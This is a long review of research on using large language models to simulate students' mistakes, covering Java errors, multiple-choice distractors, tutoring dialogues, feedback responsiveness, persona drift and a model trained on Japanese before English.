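A program with a logical error can run but give the wrong result, for example because it checks for ages above 18 when it should include 18. In *Simulating Students’ Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared students' logical errors with errors that five models made on request. The human data came from 410 students who took an introductory Java course at Virginia Tech in 2019. The researchers discarded correct programs and programs that would not compile, and kept 74,080 different wrong programs for 37 problems.

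Each model had to write several programs per problem, each with exactly one logical error that a student could plausibly make. The researchers tried three kinds of prompt. Direct prompting asked for the programs straight away. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model first described the intended error in one to three sentences. With Self-Refine, one copy of the model criticized the programs and another rewrote those the first had faulted, for up to four rounds.

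To compare two programs, the researchers converted each into a syntax tree, which shows the program's parts and how they fit together. They then counted the changes it takes to turn one tree into the other. Replacing "<" with "<=" is one change. Similarity to real work is the distance from a simulated program to the closest student program for the same problem, so lower is better. Diversity is the average distance between a model's own programs for one problem. Each cell gives the results for direct, chain-of-thought and Self-Refine prompting, in that order:

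| Model | Distance to closest student program | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.5 / 24.9 / 16.4 | 63.3 / 61.3 / 46.9 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 39.7 / 33.5 / 16.2 | 43.4 / 54.9 / 44.4 |
| GPT-4o | 34.3 / 20.4 / 49.9 | 25.3 / 39.9 / 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7 / 87.4 / 82.0 | 63.0 / 72.6 / 59.3 |
| GPT-5 | 93.8 / 100.6 / 80.6 | 52.5 / 60.3 / 60.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and GPT-4o came closer to the students than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did with every prompt. No prompt was best for every model. Self-Refine more than halved Grok's distance from the students but increased GPT-4o's.

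GPT-5's programs differed more from the closest student program than they did, on average, from one another. They varied, but they clustered around solutions that no student in the sample had written. Length may explain part of the gap, since a longer program has more parts to change. The researchers did not adjust for length, and they did not report a human-to-human baseline, the distance from one student's program to the closest program by a classmate.

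Two annotators then looked at 205 programs by students and 196 by Claude with Self-Refine, without knowing which were which. They took 84% of Claude's programs for student work. The study does not report how many of the real student programs they took for student work, so the 84% doesn't measure how well they told the two apart. They also rated how authentic each error seemed on a five-point scale, and Claude's errors averaged 4.27, compared with 3.78 for the students'.

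The types of error explain this odd result:

| Type of error | Students | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Boundary, such as stopping one step early | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Misunderstood task or method | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Misused built-in function | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Variable used outside its scope | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Wrong data type | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Endless loop | 1.5% | 0.5% |
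| Other, including several faults at once | 28.3% | 7.1% |

Claude mostly made neat, single mistakes of the kind found in textbooks, and errors that looked like one clear misconception scored higher on the rating scale. About a third of Claude's errors would have to change type to match the students' profile. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two profiles is about 0.09 nats, ten times what chance alone would produce with samples of this size. The prompt partly explains the mismatch, because it required exactly one error per program. But even with the "other" category excluded, 23% of Claude's errors would have to change type.

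On harder problems, the simulated errors were more varied and less like the students'. Keramati and colleagues judged difficulty by the number of submissions, which averaged 1,187 for the easiest third of problems and 4,125 for the hardest. Harder problems usually need longer programs, which alone would increase both distances. But they also had more student programs to match, which should have made a close match easier to find.

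### Which wrong option students choose

Students and models that get a multiple-choice question wrong choose from the same few wrong options, called distractors. For *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) collected 3,202 questions in six subjects, each with four options and a record of how many students chose each one. Models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters answered the questions without role-play. When a model was wrong, it picked the students' most popular distractor 49% to 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three distractors.

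Much of this agreement depended on the format. The researchers got those figures by showing the model all the options and asking for a letter. When they instead measured the probability the model assigned to the text of each option, without showing it the others, the figures fell to between 39% and 44%.

Liu and colleagues also computed an alignment score, which divides the share of students who chose the model's distractor by the share who chose the most popular one. If 30%, 20% and 15% of students chose the three distractors and the model picks the second, it scores 20/30, or 0.67. Choosing a distractor at random would average 0.72 in this example, so the averages of 0.73 to 0.80 in the letter format are less impressive than they sound.

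Role-play did no better in the simulated classes of Acquaye and colleagues, where the most popular wrong answer matched that of real students on about 31% to 47% of the questions, depending on the model. Chance is 33% for questions with four options, since three of them are wrong, though the researchers put it at 25%. The weakest models were therefore probably no better than guessing. The simulated classes did predict pass rates well, so a simulation can identify the hard questions without showing what makes them hard. Matches were usually most common for measurement problems and least common for algebra, where students' errors are more varied.

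Worden and colleagues asked four models which distractor pupils chose most often. The models answered correctly up to 47.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% for guessing. When asked which distractor pupils chose least often, they scored 15 percentage points below chance. They could apparently recognize some well-known misconceptions but could not tell a rare mistake from a common one.

Some of the models' own mistakes have causes that students don't share. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) compares three models with 267 first-year physics students. On one question, which 87% of the students got right, GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer in 97% of its attempts. The researchers traced the problem to the word "comoving" and replaced it with "attached". A teacher who used GPT-5.2's errors to predict where students would struggle would have wrongly expected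 them to struggle with this question.

### Producing a mistake to order

Another approach is to tell the model what the student gets wrong. *Learning to Make Mistakes* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) used multiple-choice school mathematics questions for which experts had written the wrong options and labeled them with misconceptions. Given a question and a misconception, the model had to pick the answer that a student with that misconception would choose. GPT-4.1 answered 92.4% of the questions correctly when solving them itself, but picked the wrong answer that matched the misconception only 66.3% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the figures were 74.1% and 40.6%.

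Ross and Andreas then developed MISTAKE, a method that creates practice examples without any student data. It starts with a question, such as "What is the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10?", whose correct answer is 27. The model proposes a wrong answer, say 17, and infers a misconception that would explain it, such as believing that the range is the largest number. The model then answers the question again as a student with that misconception. If the result is again 17, the explanation is consistent with the answer. A vague explanation, such as "does not subtract the smallest number from the largest", fails this check because it could lead to many different answers.

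The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on such examples, with extra weight on those that passed. Its accuracy at picking the matching wrong answer rose only from 40.8% to 44.4%. The check helped more with inventing wrong answers, raising the share of the model's answers that matched one of the experts' from 22.6% to 37.1%. GPT-4.1, which received no extra training, also improved, from 44.7% to 49.0%.

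About half of GPT-4.1's wrong answers still did not match any of the experts' wrong answers. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) likewise reports that distractors written by different models resemble one another but mostly differ from those by people. Using several models therefore does not guarantee a wider range of human errors.

Different mistakes can also lead to the same wrong answer. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, tried to generate all the plausible mistakes behind a given answer. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a word problem and a wrong answer, and asked it to write the work of a confident seventh-grader who makes one mistake and gets that answer. In one problem, Jason has 90 minutes to drive 120 miles and drives at 60 miles per hour for the first 30 minutes. He must average 90 miles per hour for the rest of the trip to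 arrive on time, but the given wrong answer is 60. One simulated pupil thinks that Jason has already covered 60 miles, which leaves 60 for the last hour. Another correctly finds that 90 miles remain but divides them by the full hour and a half instead of the hour that is left, so the two pupils need different explanations from a teacher.

Many of the solutions were less convincing. A common fault was to solve the problem correctly and then change the result to match the required answer. In a problem about plastic spoons, Claude correctly found that a package held 10, then subtracted 6 to get 4, although nothing in the problem justified the 6.

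Ikram and colleagues used two filters on 26,584 solutions. One model rated how typical each was of a seventh-grader and gave 67.3% the highest score. Another model, which the researchers had fine-tuned to continue faulty work, received each solution without its ending and reached the intended wrong answer for only 42.9%. A solution can evidently sound like a student's without leading to the student's answer. The second filter is imperfect too, since it recovered the answer for only 70.2% of the original data set's solutions.

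The filters also let some forced solutions through. In one for Jason's trip, the pupil correctly finds 90 miles per hour and then replaces it with 60, because Jason has already been driving at that speed. No real seventh-graders took part in the study. GPT-3.5-turbo had written the wrong solutions in the original data set, so the study tests whether one model can explain another's mistakes.

### Whether stronger models make worse novices

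The Java results are only weak evidence that stronger models are worse at playing beginners. With all three prompts, GPT-5 was farther from the students than the older GPT-4o was. But these are the only two of the five models from the same company, and Claude Sonnet 4, which is also strong at programming, came close to the students. Differences in coding style or program length could also produce the same ranking.

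The answer also depends on the task. Ross and Andreas found that stronger models were better at working out what follows from a misconception, probably because this takes mathematical skill. Size made little difference to how well models chose popular distractors. The largest Qwen model picked the distractor students chose most often 59% of the time, and the smallest did so 52% of the time. The comparison is uneven, because the largest model got 435 questions wrong and the smallest got 1,781 wrong.

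The best evidence that more capable models tend to correct mistakes comes from Ikram and colleagues, who told models to continue a pupil's unfinished solution and preserve its mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct answer instead in 70.4% of cases, compared with 34.4% for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. But among Google's Gemma 4 models, the largest reached the pupil's wrong answer most often, 57.6% of the time, compared with 42.2% for the smallest. Capability alone therefore doesn't predict whether a model will correct the mistakes.

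### Plausible mistakes and common mistakes

Suppose 100 pupils add 1/2 and 1/3. Sixty get it right, 25 write 2/5, and the other 15 give a dozen different answers. A model asked for a plausible mistake might write 2/5 all 100 times. A teacher shown any one of those answers would believe a pupil wrote it. But together they look nothing like the real class's answers, because they include no correct ones and none of the rarer mistakes.

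When a prompt asks for a mistake, whether the simulated pupil errs is already decided. A simulator of a population must also reproduce how often pupils err, how their errors divide among types, and which errors occur together in the same pupil. For example, the pupils who write 2/5 on one question should mostly write 2/9 on the next.

Most of the tests described so far can't detect a failure of this kind. In the Java study, a simulated error counted as an equally close match whether one of the 410 students had made it or a hundred had. Ross and Andreas compared their simulated wrong answers with distractors that experts considered likely, not with the ones pupils actually chose. The same gap appeared in second-language English, where GPT-4o made far too many errors.

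Keramati and colleagues describe a 2024 study by MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues that compared bugs written by GPT-4 with those of computing students. GPT-4 did not produce a realistic mixture of bugs without guidance, but it did when the prompt described the common errors and how often each one typically occurs. This is useful to a teacher who has such figures and wants more examples, but the figures don't exist for an exercise that no student has tried yet.

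### Predicting mistakes from past work

*Embracing Imperfection* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses students' own past work, instead of general figures, to predict how 100 of them would do on Python exercises. Each student had completed 50 exercises within a week. The model received 40 of them, with human annotators' notes on what the student had done wrong, and had to predict how the student did on the other 10.

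The method involves no training. The model lists the concepts that each past exercise required, such as loops or sorting, and marks whether the student handled them well. It combines these marks into a description of the student's grasp of every concept. For a new exercise, it looks up the five most relevant concepts and the past exercise that shares the most of them, then predicts whether the student will succeed and what might go wrong. It then writes the student's program and revises it up to three times to fit the prediction.

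The table shows how often the models correctly predicted whether a student would solve an exercise. The simpler methods gave the model a past exercise, the student's general level, or both:

| Model | Best simpler method | With the description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

GPT-4o also predicted the nature of the errors better. Another model, o1-mini, scored how well GPT-4o's descriptions of what the student would do agreed with the annotators' notes. On a scale from 1 to 5, the score rose from 3.01 to 3.90.

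The gain requires a capable model and a long record. In a subset of 15 students, GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.53 with 10 past exercises, 0.77 with 30 and 0.94 with 40. However, showing GPT-4o two relevant past exercises instead of one lowered its accuracy from 0.94 to 0.73.

Other attempts to predict individual answers have been much less successful. Worden and colleagues found that the best of their four models was only about five percentage points more accurate than always predicting a correct answer, which would have been right 51.3% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 85.4% of the correct answers but only 12.6% of the wrong ones. The annotators' notes on each past error may partly explain Wu and colleagues' success. Wu and colleagues also did not compare their method with always predicting the more common outcome, which would have been a useful check.

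Wu and colleagues report that weaker students were harder to simulate, because the model had to reproduce their particular mistakes and not just write a correct program. Careless slips, such as a typing error by a good programmer, were nearly impossible to predict. The method works best for errors like Ben's, which follow from something the student consistently gets wrong, and can rarely predict slips like Ana's. It also treats the student's knowledge as fixed during the week, so it doesn't simulate learning.

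Predicting that a student will fail is still easier than predicting the exact wrong answer. Yang and colleagues designed a mathematics test of whether a simulator can identify a student's exact answer. The simulator sees four answers to a problem, one from the student and three that other students commonly gave, and has to pick the student's own. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the student was wrong, the correct answer is often among the alternatives, so a simulator that always picks the correct answer will do badly. Picking the answer that fits the most common misconception can also fail, because this student may have a different one.

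## Simulated students in conversation with a teacher

Ben, the pupil who adds the tops and the bottoms of fractions, has written 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3. A simulator can easily copy that answer, so the simulated Ben's reply to the teacher is better evidence of whether the simulator is following Ben's wrong rule. If the teacher only says that 2/5 is wrong, Ben will probably be puzzled, defend his answer or try something else that fails. If the teacher points out that 2/5 is less than 1/2, he may start to doubt his rule. If the simulated Ben answers 5/6 in both cases, the simulator is not following the wrong rule.

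A conversation can test whether a simulated learner's knowledge, beliefs and habits persist between turns, and whether they change for the right reasons. Few evaluations have tested this, although Yang and colleagues' StudentSim includes a measure of response to guidance.

### Predicting a real student's next reply

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses chats from Eedi, a British platform for school mathematics. In each chat, a trained tutor helps a middle-school student with one multiple-choice problem. One student, Mariana, has to put −5, −8, 7 and −6 in descending order. When the tutor asks which number is the biggest, Mariana writes "Ohh -5". The tutor explains that 7 is the only positive number, and Mariana eventually picks the right option.

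For each student turn in 382 test chats, a simulator received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply, which the researchers compared with the student's actual reply. Because the simulator never continued from its own earlier replies, this tests individual fidelity one turn at a time. It does not show whether a simulated student would stay consistent through a whole conversation.

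The comparison used seven measures. One is whether the two replies are the same type of turn, such as answering a mathematics question, asking for information, admitting confusion, acknowledging the tutor or going off topic. Another is whether both answers are right or both wrong. A third, for cases where the student was wrong, is whether the simulator made the same error. Two more compare the meaning and the wording of the replies.

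The other two measures, which depend on models that the researchers trained, are less informative. One estimates how much a reply changes the student's apparent mastery of each skill, and the other estimates how likely the tutor's real next message would be after the simulated reply. The model behind the mastery measure ranks a turn the student will get right above one they will get wrong only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The tutor measure ranges only from 0.191 to 0.204 across all the simulators.

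The researchers prompted GPT-4.1 in several ways. The simplest prompt contained only a few guidelines on behaving like a student. Others added a personality profile or a similar conversation with another student. The most informative prompt included a summary of the whole conversation, including the replies the model had to predict. Mariana's summary, for example, mentions that she first chose −5 as the largest number. The researchers instead gave GPT-5 mini, which reasons before answering, a description of the measures.

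The researchers also fine-tuned two small Llama models on 1,147 other chats from Eedi. They gave these models a second round of training by generating four possible replies to each of many turns, scoring them on the seven measures and training the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. These are some of the results:

| Simulator | Same type of turn | Both right or both wrong | Same error | Overlap in wording (0–1) |
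|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, guidelines only | 50.0% | 59.3% | 2.2% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4.1, similar conversation | 50.9% | 59.9% | 3.2% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 mini, told the measures | 57.6% | 58.7% | 0.9% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1, summary of this conversation | 51.0% | 67.6% | 18.7% | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 66.5% | 55.6% | 8.2% | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, second round | 68.4% | 57.6% | 5.3% | 0.32 |

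The published figures for errors are all consistent with a total of 908 wrong student replies. With that total, GPT-4.1 reproduced about 20 of them when given guidelines alone and 170 when given the summary, while the best fine-tuned model reproduced 74. GPT-5 mini reproduced only about eight, even though its prompt listed errors among the things to match.

The second round of training slightly improved most scores but lowered the number of matching errors. The fine-tuned models' own replies seldom contained the student's error, so there were few good examples to prefer. Rewarding the 3B model only for matching errors barely helped. Its score, measured on a fifth of the test chats, rose from 5.1% to 5.6%.

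### Why prompting looks good on correctness

Prompted models were slightly better than fine-tuned ones at matching whether the student was right or wrong, but mainly because they usually gave correct answers, as the students did. If a student answers 70% of the tutor's questions correctly, a simulator that is always right matches the student 70% of the time. A more realistic simulator, which also answers 70% correctly but makes its mistakes at random, matches the student only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

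The models rank differently when compared on overall proportions. The fine-tuned models came much closer than the prompted ones to the students' proportions of right answers, wrong answers and turns that were neither, although both kinds of model were right more often than real students. The fine-tuned models also came closer in how often they acknowledged the tutor or went off topic. The prompted models asked for information too often, while the fine-tuned ones hardly ever asked for it.

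GPT-4.1's replies were too long, and the fine-tuned models' replies were too short. Real students averaged 4.1 words per turn, compared with 10.9 for GPT-4.1 when it had a similar conversation as an example and 2.3 for the larger fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned models probably wrote too little because the program always chose the most likely next token, and 62% of real replies have three words or fewer. Their replies also contained few typing errors and varied little from one student to the next, whereas some real students write at length and others sound helpless throughout.

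Three people who had taught or tutored mathematics checked the results on 190 turns. Their judgments agreed well with the automatic measures and ranked the simulators in much the same way. For errors, the human sample was too small to distinguish the fine-tuned model from GPT-4.1 with guidelines alone. The two models scored 6.1% and 4.1%, which is consistent with 3 and 2 matches out of 49 wrong answers. GPT-4.1 with the summary had 12 matches.

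### How predictable a student's reply is

No simulator could match every reply, because a student might well have written something else at the same point. Suppose that, of 100 students at the same point in the same conversation, 65 answer the tutor's question correctly, 15 make one error, 10 make another, and the last 10 each make an error that nobody else makes. If a simulator sampled its replies in exactly these proportions, then when a real student made an error, it would reproduce that error only about 10% of the time. By this standard, the fine-tuned Llama model's 8.2% might be quite good.

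A simulator that always chose the most likely reply would always give the right answer and reproduce no errors, however well it modelled the students. All the simulators in the study except GPT-5 mini chose the most likely token at each step, so the low error scores partly reflect this setting. Scarlatos and colleagues also tried random sampling, which made the replies longer and more varied but less like the real ones. A test of population fidelity would generate many replies for each turn and compare the proportions of different replies with those from many real students, but two students seldom have the same conversation.

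GPT-4.1's result with the summary is harder to excuse, because the model had a description of how the student behaved, including mistakes, and still reproduced fewer than one error in five. Even with the summary, the ceiling is below 100%, because one paragraph can leave out small mistakes and may not include when each one occurred. Experienced tutors could provide a practical ceiling by reading each conversation and predicting the student's next reply, but in this study they only rated the models' replies.

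### Feedback that should not help

A simulated student who keeps making mistakes may still respond unrealistically to teaching. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested this by giving simulated students good and bad feedback on the same wrong answer.

A student who calculates 182 − 125 as 63 has subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in the last column, 5 − 2, instead of borrowing. Targeted feedback addresses this misconception. Misaligned feedback addresses a different misconception about the same kind of problem, for example about how to line up the digits. Generic feedback says only that the answer is wrong and that the student should try again. According to the researchers, a faithful simulated student should usually correct the answer after targeted feedback and seldom after the other two kinds.

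Their Selective Flip Score measures the difference. *F*_T, *F*_M and *F*_G are the shares of cases in which the simulated student switches to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback:

score = *F*_T − ½(*F*_M + *F*_G)

The score is 1 if the student always switches after targeted feedback and never otherwise. It is 0 if the kind of feedback makes no difference.

The researchers tested seven models on problems from two collections. Malrule contains mathematics problems with wrong answers produced by known faulty rules, and the other collection consists of Eedi's multiple-choice questions, whose wrong options have misconception labels. The prompt gave the model the problem and the wrong answer, and told it to respond as a student who believed that answer was right. These are the results for Malrule:

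| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-80B Instruct | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

For Llama 3.3 70B, the score is 0.91 − (0.89 + 0.73)/2 = 0.10. Even this small score overstates how much the relevance of the feedback mattered. The score equals (*F*_T − *F*_M) + ½(*F*_M − *F*_G), which here is 0.02 + 0.08. Most of it comes from the model correcting itself more often after a specific hint than after a generic one, whether or not the hint addressed the misconception.

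Scores on the Eedi questions were similar, from 0.00 to 0.11. Asking the model to consider whether the feedback fitted its own approach made little difference, and no score exceeded 0.14.

The models usually gave a plausible reason for changing their answer, sometimes one the teacher had not mentioned. In one problem, the simulated student answered 13 when asked to solve |*x* + 1| = −14. The misaligned feedback was a warning against splitting the absolute value into separate terms. The student replied that an absolute value can never be negative, which is correct and is exactly the point the targeted feedback would have contained. Do and colleagues conclude that the models solve the problem again whenever someone tells them they are wrong. The models that most often found the right answer after generic feedback also had the lowest scores.

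Training changed this behavior considerably. GPT-4o-mini wrote example replies in which a student corrects the answer after targeted feedback, but after other feedback keeps the answer, questions the teacher or remains confused. Fine-tuning on these examples raised Qwen3-4B's score by 0.555 on Malrule and 0.250 on the Eedi questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 0.447 and 0.090. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward corrections after targeted feedback and penalize them after the other two kinds of feedback. This generally raised the scores further.

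Models trained on one collection also improved on the other, so they had not just memorized particular problems. But the training used no reactions from real students. The models learned the rule that the score measures, and their higher scores do not show that they had become more like students.

### Is the test fair?

One objection to the test is that the prompt did not tell the model which misconception to simulate. A model told only that its answer is 63 has to infer the misconception behind it, and sometimes several could explain the answer. The "misaligned" feedback may then fit the inferred misconception as well as the targeted feedback does.

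Do and colleagues partly answer this objection with another version of the test, in which the model had to explain its wrong answer before it received feedback. Several models, especially the stronger ones, gave coherent explanations that matched the intended misconception. They still corrected themselves after any kind of feedback, so failure to guess the misconception can't be the whole explanation. The researchers did not try naming the misconception in the prompt, which might have made it more stable.

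The more serious objection is that the researchers decided how a faithful student should behave without measuring how real students do. A student like Ana, who miscounted, would probably find her mistake as soon as a teacher told her to try again, while Ben might not understand even a targeted explanation. If real students corrected themselves in 40% of cases after targeted feedback and 30% after each of the other kinds, their score would be 0.10, the same as Llama 3.3 70B's. Comparing the three rates separately would reveal the difference, since Llama corrected itself about twice as often as these hypothetical students, or more, after every kind of feedback.

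Do and colleagues cite research showing that misconceptions are systematic and persistent, which makes it likely that real students would be more selective than these models. They acknowledge that human-written feedback and human judges would strengthen their results, but they do not address the lack of a student baseline. Researchers could obtain one by giving real students with known misconceptions one of the three kinds of feedback at random. The test is good evidence that most of these models' responses don't depend on the content of the feedback, but without a student baseline it can't show how far their scores are from those of a real class.

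### What teachers noticed

Teachers who have worked with simulated students can compare them with their own pupils. For MathDial, a collection of 2,861 conversations, 90 teachers tried to help a simulated sixth-grader correct a mistake in a math word problem. GPT-3.5 played the student, with instructions to believe a wrong solution it had produced earlier. In *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?* (2025), Martynova, Macina and colleagues analyzed the conversations and interviewed 12 of the teachers for an hour each.

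The teachers rated 79% of the conversations as typical of a sixth-grader, but these ratings may partly reflect how well the lesson went. The teachers resolved the student's confusion in 83% of the conversations they rated typical and only 43% of the others, which were also longer.

In the interviews, the teachers said the simulated students showed a narrower range of behavior than they see in class. Ten of the 12 found the simulated students rather attentive, and eight noticed little emotion in them. The teachers' own pupils often become frustrated, afraid or embarrassed when confused, and eight teachers said some give up or go quiet, whereas the simulated students always tried again. Teachers also found the simulated students' language too complex and too full of formulas for children.

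Some teachers thought the simulated students gave in too quickly. One said that "a human student is not going to immediately abandon a solution". The written comments on the conversations also include the opposite complaint. Teachers mentioned repetitive answers in 51 of 377 comments, and some were frustrated when the student would not move on from a wrong solution, though several recognized this as normal pupil behavior.

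The simulated students also talked too much, contributing 68% of the words in their conversations, compared with 12% to 34% for real students in four other collections. Those collections cover whole-class mathematics lessons and one-to-one language tutoring, so the comparison is loose. The Eedi chats are a closer match, and students wrote about 22% of the words in them, as estimated from average turn lengths.

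A teacher in the interviews observed that the simulated students asked no questions to improve their understanding, and Martynova and colleagues recommend encouraging such questions. This finding may already be out of date, since GPT-4.1 asked for information more often than the real students did in the Eedi chats. GPT-3.5 was an old model by the time of the interviews, and the teachers relied partly on memory, with three of their own conversations as reminders. Their complaint that simulated students agree too readily is less likely to be out of date, because Do and colleagues found the same tendency in much newer models.

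### Staying in character

Even a simulated student who reacts well at first may gradually stop behaving as the prompt describes, which researchers call persona drift. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, studied it in simulated students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The prompts described symptoms such as losing focus and interrupting people, at low, moderate or high intensity.

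Five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, played these students in nine-exchange conversations with a friend about the school day. After every third exchange, the simulated student filled in a questionnaire about their own symptoms, and the researchers then removed the questionnaire from the conversation. Three models that had not seen the prompt rated the symptoms visible in the latest three exchanges. The questionnaire and the ratings are both scored from 0 to 36.

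In free conversation, the self-reports of simulated students with severe symptoms changed by only 0.1 points from beginning to end, while observers' ratings fell by 4.0 points. For moderate symptoms, self-reports fell by 0.3 points and observers' ratings by 2.8. A test of only whether the model could still describe its role would not have detected the drop in observers' ratings.

The decline almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the friend with fixed questions about lessons, group work and homework. For severe symptoms, the observers' ratings then fell by only 0.1 points, 97% less than before. This does not prove that the questions kept the model in character. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that a free conversation may drift to subjects that give the student little reason to mention attention or organization, and the observers can rate only what they see. The fixed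 questions kept bringing the conversation back to attention and organization.

The self-reports can also mislead because a model's answers to a questionnaire are evidently a poor guide to how it will play the part. In a separate experiment, students whose prompt said only "You are a student" gave themselves an average score of 18.2, about the same as students with moderate ADHD (18.0). But observers who read the students' accounts of a school day gave the first group 4.4 and the moderate group 16.6.

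In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) observed a much larger decline in longer conversations. They generated 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, 14 of them by the student, with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. This time the prompt told the friend to keep the conversation on lectures, group work and homework, so a change of subject is less likely to explain the whole decline. Four models rated the student's symptoms after every four turns on a scale from 0 to 54. With no intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

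The researchers then tried inserting extra instructions during the conversation. They used either a brief reminder for the model to remember its role or a fuller one that repeated the entire description. In some conversations they inserted these reminders at fixed times, and in others only after the ratings had changed markedly. In a third method, another model compared the student's latest ratings with the first ones, symptom by symptom, and wrote specific advice on what to show more or less of. Each instruction stayed in the context only for the student's next reply.

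| Extra instruction | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Brief reminder, fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Brief reminder, after a change | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, after a change | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific advice, after a change | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

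The last column covers the period after the second rating, when the instructions could first have an effect. Waiting for a change in the ratings had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule. The specific advice worked far better than the other methods, but it was based on the same 18 symptoms that the observers rated, so the simulated student may have learned what to display for a high rating rather than how to be a more convincing person. The same four models both played and judged the students.

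A stable score may still be unrealistic. Leins and colleagues used each conversation's first rating as the target, so if the first performance was exaggerated, their method would preserve the exaggeration. Real students with ADHD do not show their symptoms in every few lines of conversation, so some of the decline might make the simulation more natural. Neither study recorded real students talking to a friend, so nobody knows how much their ratings would change over the same number of turns.

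Researchers could make this comparison for second-language English with existing data. They could count errors separately in the early and late turns of Gao and colleagues' dialogues to see whether a simulated Japanese speaker who drops articles at the beginning still drops them at the end. The same count in the real ICNALE interviews would show how much a learner's error rate normally changes during a conversation.

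## Models trained on learner data instead of prompted

A model prompted to play a Japanese learner of English can still use articles correctly. Training can change this in two ways. Researchers can limit how much English a model learns, so that its mistakes come from gaps in its English. Or they can fine-tune a capable model on real learners' work until it produces similar work.

In *Evaluating the Generalisation of an Artificial Learner*, Stearns, Ballier and colleagues (2024) trained one model on EFCAMDAT, a large collection of learners' essays, and another on text with synthetic errors. They hid words in texts by French undergraduates and had the models predict them. The EFCAMDAT model had the hidden word among its top predictions more often than a model of native English did. These two models' predictions differed most on texts by the weakest writers.

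Other teams trained models on one language first and English second. Matta and colleagues list four such studies from 2023 to 2025, with models of 11 to 137 million parameters. Most of these models could not generate free text, so the researchers mainly tested whether they scored grammatical sentences higher than ungrammatical ones. Dango has 1.8 billion parameters and can translate whole sentences, so researchers can compare its English with that of learners.

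### A model that learned Japanese first

Japanese web text contains a lot of English, including whole pages with an English version next to the Japanese. Matta and colleagues wanted Dango's training data to contain only about as much English as people in Japan meet in daily life. Their filter first dropped documents with too many characters from other scripts, such as Cyrillic. It then deleted lines with more than four English words in a row or more than 20 Latin letters, and dropped any document that lost over 5% of its lines. A similar filter removed Chinese. The English filter kept words such as "ok" and "Excel" and short phrases such as "stay at home order". Filtering removed about 30% of the documents and reduced the collection from 592 billion tokens to 376 billion.

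The researchers pretrained Dango on 100 billion of these tokens. They compared it with a second model trained in the same way on the unfiltered text, and with llm-jp-3, a model of the same size trained on about as much English as Japanese. They gave all three models pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which sentence each model assigned the higher probability. Guessing would be right half the time. The model trained on unfiltered text was right 91.7% of the time, although nobody had set out to teach it English, while Dango stayed near 65%. When the researchers asked Dango to translate a sentence about going to a café with cute dogs, it wrote "I am beautiful dog." Its Japanese was about as good as the other models'.

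After some training on Japanese instructions, the researchers trained Dango on English lessons. GPT-5.2 wrote one lesson for each word on a graded vocabulary list for Japanese learners. Each lesson explains the word and comments on the grammar in Japanese, and gives an example sentence in English with a translation. The researchers made six versions of Dango, one for each CEFR level, by training each version only on the lessons up to its level. They compared the B2 version with real learners.

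Dango's training data included no writing by learners, and the English in its lessons was meant to be correct. Any resemblance between its mistakes and those of learners therefore comes from learning English imperfectly after Japanese, not from copying examples of bad English. A prompted model's training data, by contrast, may include a great deal about the mistakes Japanese speakers make.

All three models received the same lessons and then translated the same kind of Japanese sentences. The table shows their distances from Japanese students' essays and interviews in ICNALE:

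| Model | Usage JSD: essays / interviews | Error-rate JSD: essays / interviews | Error-rate BCD: essays / interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dango | 0.0104 / 0.0100 | 0.0110 / 0.0214 | 0.2467 / 0.1491 |
| Unfiltered | 0.0176 / 0.0113 | 0.0304 / 0.0554 | 0.2502 / 0.4184 |
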